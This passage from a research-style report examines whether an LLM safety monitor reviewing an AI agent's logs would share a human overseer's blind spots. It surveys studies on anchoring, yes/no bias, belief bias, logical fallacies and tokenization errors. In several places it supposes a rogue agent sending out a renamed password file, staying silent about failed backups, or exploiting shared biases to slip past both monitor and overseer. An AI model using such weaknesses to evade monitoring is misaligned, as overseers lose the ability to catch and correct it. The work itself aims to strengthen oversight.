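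The effect is more complicated in a conversation. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight models decisions to make with no earlier message, after a neutral message from a user, or after a message in which the user showed one of nine biases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the model's biases, regardless of direction, was 0.35 with no earlier message, 0.44 after a neutral one and 0.40 after a biased one. Most of the change therefore came from having an earlier message, and the biased content slightly reduced it. In six of the eight models, this average was higher after a biased message than with no message.

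Users did not pass their particular biases on to the models. A message that displayed anchoring made the models no more prone to anchoring than a message that displayed something else, and the content of the messages had little effect on anchoring or confirmation bias. An overseer who writes a monitor's instructions might therefore not pass their own biases on to it. But a company that tests its monitor on isolated questions could underestimate the biases the monitor will show in a longer exchange.

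### Moral choices and the form of the question

Deciding whether an agent behaved acceptably is partly a moral judgement. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans to 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When breaking a moral rule would have brought more benefit than harm, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning that they usually endorsed doing nothing over acting.

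A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again, along with an error that people did not make. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so these models' advice on the same physical act depended on how the question was worded. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither. So even the omission bias, which the study's title calls an amplified human bias, may count as non-human in some settings. A monitor with that bias might be lenient toward an agent that notices the backups have stopped and tells nobody.

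The tendency to answer "no" could change the monitor's verdict on any log. A "no" stops the agent if the company asks "Is this conduct acceptable?" but lets it carry on if the company asks "Is this conduct unacceptable?" Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

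*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested which features of a yes-or-no question influence a model's answer. In such a question, the word "yes", its place in the list of options and the act of affirming what the question proposes all coincide. Huang separated them by asking about the same act with "approve" and with "oppose", printing the options in both orders, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang ran 1.35 million trials across 20 dilemmas and ten recent models, and scored each influence from −1 to +1.

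Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its extended reasoning turned off, had an overall pull of −0.91 towards "no", of which −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position as the second option. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 on the same test, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. The usual check, which asks a yes-or-no question both ways round, cannot detect this pull. Turning on reasoning changed the mix of pulls in most models but did not remove them, though all the pulls were small in Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting.

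In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that the form of a question had large effects. The three models they tested picked the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance, and in paired comparisons, 30% to 66% of their choices depended on the order of the options. Triggers for biases of judgement, such as anchors, moved answers by only 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, although the measures are not strictly comparable. Warning the models greatly reduced the effect of option order but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on the tests for biases of judgement.

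If a bias towards one answer raises the monitor's miss rate equally on every log, it does not concentrate the monitor's misses on the logs that are hardest for people. In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the covariance is then zero, and the overseer catches the monitor's misses at the usual rate. Such errors are dangerous to a company that relies on the monitor alone, but a second reader handles them fairly well. They are also easy to reduce. When Huang let models state their decisions in free text and had another model record them, two recorders agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored. The results also closely tracked the models' separate ratings of the same acts.

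### Whether longer reasoning removes the bias

Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can override. If a reasoning model's written steps work like human deliberation, writing more of them should reduce bias.

Kraishan tested this by comparing reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, and by requesting limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning models were no less biased. Their bias scores, ignoring direction, averaged 0.03 higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Bias didn't reliably shrink in any model as the model used more tokens, and none of the six biases depended on the amount of reasoning.

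The number of tokens the models used often had little relation to the requested limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens on average at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between about 1,070 and 1,620 at every setting, including zero. The study therefore compares little reasoning with none in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and covers only a narrow range in the other two models.

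Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, came to the opposite conclusion after simulating price negotiations. One model played the seller and another the buyer of an item from a set of 161 online advertisements. In some negotiations the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target, and in some of those they also warned the buyer about the tactic. They scored the final price p from the buyer's side:

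buyer's score = (highest acceptable price − p) / (highest acceptable price − buyer's target price)

A buyer who pays the target price scores 1, and a buyer who pays the highest acceptable price scores 0. The anchor's effect is how far this score falls compared with negotiations in which the seller had no such instruction.

| Buyer | Fall in score, no warning | Fall in score, with warning |
|---|---|---|
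| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but their figures fully support this only for QwQ. OpenAI's o1 lost as much as GPT-4o until the researchers told it what the seller was doing.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the remaining disagreement. A buyer has a target price and can return to it in each round of reasoning. Kraishan's models had to choose a level on a scale and had no standard of their own to check it against, so more reasoning did not give them a better basis for choosing. An opening price is also a real move in a negotiation and may reveal something about what the seller will accept, whereas an anchor in Kraishan's questions is irrelevant by design. Resisting a high opening price may therefore reflect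 bargaining skill as much as freedom from bias.

QwQ differs from Qwen2.5 in its training as well as in how long it reasons, so either difference could explain the gap between them. Kraishan avoided this problem with Claude and GPT-5.1 by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. But Kraishan's five anchoring questions could easily miss a modest improvement, and GPT-5.1 barely reasoned at all in that study, whereas Takenami and colleagues set o1 to its highest level of effort.

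If the task is what matters, the company can make the monitor's work more like the buyer's. A monitor with a list of approved servers can check the password transfer against it, and reasoning should help with that. A monitor that has to rate the overall risk of a log from 0 to 100 is closer to Kraishan's models, and longer reasoning may not reduce the anchor's effect. Drawing attention to the anchor may not help much either. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions, but by less than a tenth, and the fall was not statistically significant.

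### Where the biases come from

A bias found in these tests may not appear when the monitor reads a log unlike anything in its training data. Whether it does depends on how the model acquired the bias.

Human text is the obvious source of these biases. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. This could produce anchoring even if no writer had ever been anchored. Numbers close together in a text are often similar, as an asking price and a sale price are, so guessing near the last number is a good way to predict the next one. This habit should carry over even to logs about software that nobody has written about, because those logs contain numbers too, whereas a bias that depends on particular phrases should carry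 over only where those phrases recur. If Koralus and Wang-Maścianica are right that models learn a general human procedure of reasoning from text, models should make a wider range of human errors in new situations.

The biases may also come from instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. Those examples often include people's reasoning and decisions. Itzhak and others reported in 2024 that models often show stronger biases after instruction tuning than before it. The examples could create the bias or bring out one the model already had.

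Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these explanations by swapping instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every combination three times with different random starting conditions, then measured 32 biases in each resulting model. If the instruction data created the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar bias profiles. If pretraining did, models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar profiles.

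The second pattern fitted better. Itzhak and colleagues scored how well the models fell into groups, where near 0 means no real groups and 1 means tight groups that are far apart. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. They found the same order in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers. With their usual tuning, T5 showed the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and OLMo showed the reverse. When the instruction data was swapped, most of the models kept the direction of their pretrained model. Belief bias, covered in the next section, behaved similarly.

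A score of 0.104 is still close to zero, so the groups are loose, and the biases also varied noticeably between repetitions of the same training. The two parent models differ in their internal design as well as in the text they learned from, so an effect of pretraining may not come from human text. Both are also small by current standards. The experiment does make it less likely that a developer could remove these biases just by choosing better instruction data. Where instruction tuning does matter, the bias probably depends on whether a prompt looks like the training examples. A monitor that always receives the same form of question might then show the same bias on a strange log as on a familiar one.

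Human raters' preferences enter at a later stage of training, which Itzhak and colleagues did not test. If raters find a biased answer convincing, training on their preferences rewards the bias. People also tend to assume statements are honest (truth bias), so raters could teach a monitor to accept a tidy explanation such as "backup". This would be the worst origin of the bias for the company, because on a new log the monitor would approve whatever sounds reasonable to a person, and the human overseer would likely accept the same explanation.

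Raters may also reward answers that sound careful and rational. An earlier study by Hagendorff and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, found that the intuitive errors of early GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Kraishan hypothesises that preference training has since reversed some biases. If so, a new log that resembles a known test of bias should trigger the overcorrection, but the effect of other new logs is unknown.

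Finally, a model may remember the problems. The wheel and disease problems appear in many textbooks, usually with both the typical human answer and an explanation of why it is wrong. A model could repeat either, and the company would learn nothing about how it would judge a log that resembles no textbook problem. For this reason, Valencia-Clavijo left the original wheel question out of the overall rankings and used others, such as the share of Asian or French-speaking countries in the United Nations, with pairs of anchors ranging from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90. Anchoring still appeared in most cases, which is evidence against the models only remembering the original question, although the new questions keep its format.

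The internal activity of models gives some further evidence that the biases are more than memorised answers. In the CogBias study, Huang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when a prompt encouraged a mental shortcut and when it warned against one. A simple classifier distinguished the two with about 98% accuracy. The classifier may have been detecting the instruction rather than the bias, but adjusting the model's activity along the direction that separated the two cases cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. In one model, the adjustment for biases of judgement lowered performance on other tasks by up to 19 points.

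The company can test more directly for anchoring on unfamiliar material by inventing a piece of software, writing logs for it, and adding a low risk score to a random half of them. If the overseer's and the monitor's risk estimates are both lower when the score is present, then both are anchoring on material they could not have read about, and a rogue agent could use this bias against both.

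## Belief bias and logical fallacies

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Anyone reading a log has to decide what follows from it, and people often get this wrong when they already have a view about the conclusion. Psychologists mostly study belief bias with syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises.

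An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; so whales can walk" is valid, although nobody believes the conclusion. "All students read; some readers write essays; so some students write essays" has an obviously true conclusion but is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. A person with belief bias tends to reject the first argument and accept the second. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

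A reviewer can make the same mistake when reading a log. They might reason that every nightly backup goes to an outside server, and this file went to an outside server, so the file was the nightly backup. Because that conclusion is true on most nights, it's easy to overlook that it doesn't follow from the premises.

### Syllogisms and the card task

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models have this bias. The researchers later added human participants, and the journal PNAS Nexus published the extended study as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). They wrote new problems, which no model could have read in a textbook, and gave them to nearly 1,000 people and five models, including versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

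Both the people and the models accepted more syllogisms when the conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed. When it was unbelievable, most of them were more sensitive to the logic. The syllogisms that people got wrong more often were also harder for the models, even among syllogisms of the same type. This link is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test that shows this doesn't measure how many errors people and models share.

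The models differed more from people on the Wason selection task, a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to test the rule. The right cards are D and 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. Most people choose the two symbols the rule mentions, D and 3, an error known as matching bias. They do much better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age.

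Lampinen and colleagues found that both people and models did better with realistic rules, although in two of the models the difference was only marginally significant. The models generally chose the right pair of cards more often than people did. They made the matching error less often but more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply.

This difference could help the company with the agent. Suppose the company's rule is that files with passwords must stay on its own servers. To check whether the agent followed it, a reader has to find out where the password files went and open the files that left. A person with matching bias checks the password files and the files that stayed, so they never open a renamed password file that left. A model that wastes one of its two checks on a file known to be harmless might still use the other to open a file that left, and catch the theft.

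However, the difference may depend on how one scores the models. Lampinen and colleagues scored each answer by how much more probable the question made it. When they used the answer's plain probability instead, the models' errors in some cases looked more like people's.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) largely removed belief from the problem by using terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people from an earlier experiment, using all 64 forms of syllogism. On the 27 forms that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time. The two largest models did better, and the best was right about 75% of the time.

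The forms that were hard for the PaLM 2 models were a subset of those that were hard for people. One of them has the premises "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists". Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist can be a chemist without being a baker. The only valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, which people gave only 3% of the time. The models also did very badly on this form, and the larger ones were somewhat more prone to such fallacies than the smaller ones.

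A monitor like this would read logs better than the overseer, but its misses would fall mainly where the overseer is also weak.

On the other 37 forms, the right answer is that nothing follows. People are reluctant to give that answer, but the PaLM 2 models almost never gave it, and their accuracy was close to zero. Eisape and colleagues could elicit it by questioning the models differently. Meta's Llama 2 models also failed some forms that people find easy, such as "some A are B; all B are C". So even in pure logic, the models made errors that a person could have corrected. A monitor with this weakness might reach a firm verdict when the evidence in a log doesn't settle the matter.

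### Belief bias in newer models

Some newer models have very little belief bias, at least on short syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares 14 models on problems where logic and belief agree and on problems where they conflict. The table shows the percentage of right answers for five of the models.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap |
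|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 | 57.7 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.8 |

Twelve of the 14 models did worse when logic and belief conflicted, and the average gap was 10.8 points. Model size and written reasoning alone don't explain the differences between models. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, has a large gap, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B has almost none. Near-perfect scores on three-sentence arguments may not carry over to a 400-line log. Lampinen and colleagues found almost no bias in people or models on a very easy task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", but a clear bias on the harder syllogisms.

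The bias isn't confined to syllogisms either. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Balappanawar and others found it across various rules of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A research competition in 2026 therefore penalised systems for it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a description of one entry, gives the scoring rule:

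score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much a system's verdicts depend on believability. A system's score equals its accuracy when its content effect is 0 and is about 41% lower than its accuracy when its content effect is 1.

One way to avoid the bias is to have a theorem prover check the logic instead of a language model. The entry in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) translates each sentence into a formula, and the prover then determines whether the conclusion follows. The prover handles only symbols, so belief can affect the verdict only through the translation. The same paper cites evidence from Kim and others (2025) that language models learn content-independent ways of reasoning, but that these are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. If that is right, a model can have learned the logic needed for the correct answer and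 still give a wrong one because it is more believable.

### How the erotetic theory explains a fallacy

People have no opinion about the conclusions of syllogisms about hunters and swimmers, so belief can't explain why they get them wrong. The erotetic theory of reason, which treats reasoning as a way of settling questions, offers an explanation. Richardson and colleagues, who include the theory's main proponent, Philipp Koralus, illustrate it with a card problem. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

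About 60% of people say yes. But John might have a queen, Bill a jack and Sally a king, with no ace in Mary's hand. According to the theory, people reach the wrong answer in four steps:

1. They take the first statement as a question with two possible answers, "Mary has an ace and somebody else has a king" and "John has a queen and somebody else has a jack".
2. They take "Sally has a king" as a reply to this question and keep the possibility that has the most in common with it. Only the first one mentions a king, so they drop the second.
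3. They fill in Sally as the "somebody else", which leaves a single possibility: Mary has an ace and Sally has a king.
4. They read off that Mary has an ace.

The second step causes the error. The possibility in which John has a queen doesn't include a king, but it doesn't rule one out. As in the puzzle with the ace and the queen, people can correct the error by asking another question, in this case whether Sally might have a king when John has a queen too. Koralus has proved that a reasoner who raises enough such questions will reach the conclusions that logic requires.

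The theory also predicts that the order of the statements matters. If people hear about Sally's king first, they don't yet have a question for it to answer, so they should be less likely to drop a possibility too early. Experiments on similar problems have found that people make the mistake less often in this order.

In 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested three generations of OpenAI's models on 61 problems of many kinds. GPT-3 produced the predicted human fallacy on 18% of the problems, GPT-3.5 on 33% and GPT-4 on 34%. GPT-4 still gave more right answers than GPT-3 (64% against 56%). When they asked GPT-4 whether a stated conclusion followed, instead of asking what followed, it endorsed the fallacy on only 20% of the problems. A company might therefore get better verdicts by asking its monitor to check specific claims about a log than by asking it what to conclude from the log, though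 61 problems are a small basis for that advice.

### A test with 383 problems

Many of those 61 problems came from published experiments, so the models could have read about them. The group at Oxford then wrote software that calculates what the erotetic theory predicts for any set of premises, and used it to generate new problems. The software altered simple arguments at random and kept a problem only if the predicted conclusion was a fallacy. Richardson and colleagues removed 17 problems that failed this condition and tested 38 models on the remaining 383.

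They set the problems in twelve imaginary scenes, mostly with invented vocabulary, so that remembered answers and knowledge of the world would help less. In one, an alchemist knows that either cosmic dust transmutes and vital mercury bends time, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that the dust grants immortality. The predicted fallacy is to conclude that the mercury affects spirits. This doesn't follow, because the dust could grant immortality even if the first possibility is true.

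The models had to say what, if anything, followed. Richardson and colleagues then calculated a fallacy share for each model:

fallacy share = wrong answers that match a predicted fallacy / all wrong answers

They compared each model's fallacy share with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models with higher ratings tended to have a higher fallacy share (ρ = 0.360, where ρ compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1), meaning that more of their errors were of the kind the theory expects from people. Accuracy, which averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%, had no relation to the rating.

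The trend is modest, and it looks weaker still because Richardson and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in the total number of human-like fallacies with model rating. That total should rise if higher-rated models make about as many errors as lower-rated ones and a larger share of those errors are of this kind.

They also reversed the order of the premises, and many fallacies disappeared, as the theory predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the right answer on 65% of the problems where it had previously committed a fallacy, and Gemma 3 27B on 20%. Some of these answers might have changed in a second run even if the order had stayed the same. In the paper's printed example, the scene changed too, so the order may not be the only cause.

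The group chose only problems where the theory predicts a fallacy, so the study can't show how often models commit such fallacies in ordinary reasoning. The newest models date from early 2025. The prompts printed in the paper told the models to answer immediately, although the reasoning models could use up to 2,400 tokens to think.

More importantly for the company, people were not tested on the same problems. An error counts as "human-like" here if the theory predicts it, and some of the predictions are surprising. One problem has the premises that moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded, as predicted, that moon 2 is visible. The first premise is true in every case, so it adds no information. One would want to check whether it misleads people before assuming an overseer would share the error.

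### Everyday situations

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models on the same 433 short stories about everyday events, each with two possible completions. In one story, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. People chose the expected answer 71% of the time on average.

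Details that shouldn't matter had large effects. If a painting or Chicago is north of Ali, it is still north when Ali turns around, but both people and models did better with distant places such as Chicago than with nearby objects such as paintings. In another set of stories that differed only in such details, 79% of people answered correctly when coffee was on the table, and fewer than 1% did when it was stew. With a gap this large, people may have taken the story to be about cooking the stew, so an unexpected answer isn't always a failure of reasoning.

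Studdiford and Lupyan compared people with models by sorting the stories into 11 categories and two formats, then averaging the results within each of the 22 groups. Gemma 4 12B matched people most closely, with a correlation of 0.89 between its averages and theirs. It was less accurate than people and answered 61% correctly.

The correlation of 0.89 is between group averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual stories. It means that people and the model both do worse on compass directions than on spilled water, but they could still fail on different compass problems. Within a group, the match between people and models was only moderate, and in the set that included the coffee and the stew, the correlation across single stories was 0.40. The company needs people and models to match on single logs, so the weaker, single-story correlation is the more relevant one.

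Studdiford and Lupyan also checked whether the human errors were lapses of attention. They repeated questions that members of a second group had got wrong and asked for a written justification. People who had answered a question wrongly were far more likely to get it wrong again, and some defended the wrong answer. The paper is unclear about the group's size, which it gives as both 70 and 49, and about the comparison, since repeating only wrongly answered questions would leave no correctly answered ones to compare them with. If human errors are this stable, the company won't gain much by having the same overseer read a log twice.

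To find out what makes the models err like people, Studdiford and Lupyan intervened on attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Their method has three steps:

1. They ran the model on a story such as the one in which the painting is north of Ali, and recorded how strongly it preferred the right answer.
2. They replaced one head's activity with its activity on a slightly different story. In some replacements the painting was south of Ali, which changes the right answer. In others a mountain was north of Ali, which doesn't. Heads that mattered more in the first case count as sensitive to the abstract relation, and those that mattered more in the second as sensitive to content.
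3. They switched off increasing numbers of each kind of head and measured how well the model's answers still matched people's.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match, while switching off the heads sensitive to abstract relations weakened it less than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns in the content of a story, and that people probably do much the same. If they are right, a rogue agent could mislead both people and models with a well-chosen detail, as "stew" misleads where "coffee" doesn't.

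The intervention is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more, and these heads tend to be in earlier layers, whose output the later layers use. A model with damaged early layers may stop resembling people because it no longer works properly. A fairer test would compare the content-sensitive heads with random heads from the same layers.

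The strongest models' results matched people's less closely than Gemma's did. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the stories right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human average.

### Whether the two results conflict

The Oxford group found that the errors of higher-rated models were more human-like, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan found that the most accurate models were less aligned with people. These findings are compatible because the Oxford group counted only a model's errors, while Studdiford and Lupyan compared results on all problems, so a model also differed from people when it solved problems they got wrong.

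| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the model gets wrong | 40 | 10 |
| of which the person also gets wrong | 24 | 7 |
| Share of the model's errors that the person shares | 60% | 70% |
| Error correlation (φ) | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Model errors that the person would catch | 16 | 3 |

The stronger model's remaining errors are more human-like, yet the correlation between its errors and the person's (φ) is lower. Much of the fall in φ comes from the many errors that the person still makes and the stronger model avoids. Even if the person shared all ten of the stronger model's errors, φ would be only 0.51. A company that saw φ fall from 0.53 to 0.29 might think its overseer had become more useful, when the overseer would catch a smaller share of the monitor's errors than before.

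The two studies do differ on accuracy, which was unrelated to the rating in one and much higher for the strongest models in the other. The choice of problems and the instruction to answer immediately may explain the difference. Models may also have improved since the Oxford test, which predates GPT-5.2.

Another result from Studdiford and Lupyan suggests that the stronger model in the table may be realistic. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the stories that more people got wrong, even after Studdiford and Lupyan allowed for the story's category and another model's results. So the stories that are hard for people seem to be harder for this model too, although it usually gets them right. If it fails mostly on the problems that need the most reasoning, people will share many of its few errors. Studdiford and Lupyan's correlations over all the stories can't confirm this. GPT-5.2 got about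 56 of the 433 stories wrong, and it would be more useful to know how often people got those same stories wrong.

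## Errors that come from tokens and word prediction

People and models both fall for certain fallacies, but few people miscount the r's in "strawberry", as language models have famously done. Such errors matter to the company because logs are full of server names, file names and identification codes, in which a single character can separate an approved destination from an unknown one. The errors arise mainly because models read tokens instead of letters and learn by predicting the next token.

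### How a word becomes numbers

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Most developers build it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text. Suppose the sample contains "too" five times, "tool" three times and "zoo" twice, and the letters a to z have the numbers 1 to 26.

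| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + o | 10 | oo | 27 |
| 2 | t + oo | 8 | too | 28 |
| 3 | too + l | 3 | tool | 29 |

The developer stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so most common words have their own token.

Given a new word such as "stool", the tokenizer starts with its letters, 19-20-15-15-12, and applies the merges in the same order. This gives 19-20-27-12, then 19-28-12, and finally 19-29. The model receives only 19 and 29, and nothing about the number 29 shows that it stands for a string with two o's.

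A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled, because training text contains related words that the tokenizer cuts in different places. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and both models got more than 99% right. But to count the o's in "stool", a model has to recall the spelling of each token, pick out the o's and add them up, whereas a person can see the letters. Writing out "s-t-o-o-l" first helps, because each letter then usually becomes a separate token that the model can count.

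### What counting errors depend on

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, says models had the "strawberry" failure "until recently". Smaller models still make similar errors. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models, all much smaller than the strongest current ones. Without reasoning first, the models counted the characters in an English word correctly 97.7% of the time when the word was one token and 46.2% of the time when it was six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%, although the two sets of results come from partly different models.

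Larni and colleagues attribute these errors to tokenization, and their best evidence is a comparison with random strings of the same length. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, so fewer letters are hidden inside each token. Random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference, whereas they should have been harder if unfamiliarity were the problem. Another 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

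The drop from 97.7% to 46.2% is weaker evidence, because words with more tokens are also longer. Uzan and Pinter (2025) looked at these factors separately in *CharBench*, using 175,000 strings and seven models released before 2025. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o 89%. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05), but correlated more clearly with word length (−0.21) and the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when the models had to give a letter's position, and GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a longer token. On average, the seven models located the last occurrence of a letter only 32% of the time.

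A model and a person can therefore fail on the same item for different reasons. If the log contains two 40-character file names that differ in one place, the monitor and the overseer may both miss the difference, the monitor because of how it splits the names into tokens and the overseer because comparing long strings is tedious. The overseer has a clearer advantage over the monitor when the names are short.

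### Longer tasks and tools

Most of the models in Larni and colleagues' test did much worse on two other character-level tasks. One was to give the edit distance between two strings, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B got 89% right, but no other model got more than 43%. The other task was to copy out the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, and the best score was 6.75%. Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. One Qwen model recognised palindromes 95% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it.

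Larger models have had similar trouble as tasks get longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others on tasks such as replacing letters and doing arithmetic. The models usually got short sequences entirely right, but their chance of doing so fell sharply beyond a certain length. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the same pattern on tasks meant to be easy but tedious for people.

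An ordinary computer program does these tasks without error. Uzan and Pinter point out that the "strawberry" question is equivalent to the instruction count('r', 'strawberry'). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which covers twelve models including Claude Opus 4.5, argues that extended reasoning eventually fails and that models then need to use a tool for the work. If the company lets its monitor run code, the monitor can check for an exact match between a server's name and the approved list.

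The monitor first has to recognise that it needs the tool. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues collected 15 wrong answers from GPT-4 on counting, word-swapping and cipher problems. After each one, they asked it to rate how hard the problem had been from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time. The company would do better to run the comparison automatically than to let the monitor decide when to run it.

### Numbers and glitch tokens

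Tokenizers also split numbers, and some group the digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 98765 becomes 987 and 65. A person adding these numbers on paper lines them up from the right, with the 4 above the 5, but the model receives the 4 as its own token and the 5 as part of the token 65. Adding commas aligns the groups from the right, so 1,234 ends in 234 and 98,765 ends in 765. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse reported in 2024 that adding commas made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 considerably better at addition.

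Other changes of format can also have large effects. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply three-digit numbers, it got 46% right with the numbers written in digits, but 17% with them written in words with alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". The drop could be because alternating capitals break familiar words into unusual tokens, or because the format is rare in training text. A monitor adding up the sizes of 30 uploads could make similar errors, which a calculator would again prevent.

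A glitch token is in the tokenizer's vocabulary but almost absent from the model's training text. This can happen because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that appears thousands of times in the first collection gets its own token. If the developers then filter the pages containing that string out of the training text, the model is barely trained on the token, and the values that represent it inside the model stay close to their random starting point.

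The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a frequent poster on a Reddit forum devoted to counting. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that when they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the name, it replied with the unrelated word "distribute". A person wouldn't make this error, because they can copy an odd name letter by letter. Developers can look for undertrained tokens and remove them, so this failure has mostly disappeared. But any remaining glitch tokens are likely to turn up in logs, which contain many machine-made strings of the kind that developers tend to filter out of training text.

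### Likely answers to problems with only one answer

A model that read single letters would still make some unusual errors, because pretraining rewards it for producing likely text. McCoy and colleagues predicted from this that models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on problems where likelihood should be irrelevant. They based the prediction on Bayes' rule:

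P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the problem, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. In a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, only one answer fits, so the second factor should make no difference. But suppose a model with an imperfect grasp of the cipher has to decode a message that means "if they don't code", and its first factor is 18 times as high for "code" as for "come". If "come" is 100 times as likely as "code" in that position, the model will rate "come" as more than 5 times as likely to be the answer.

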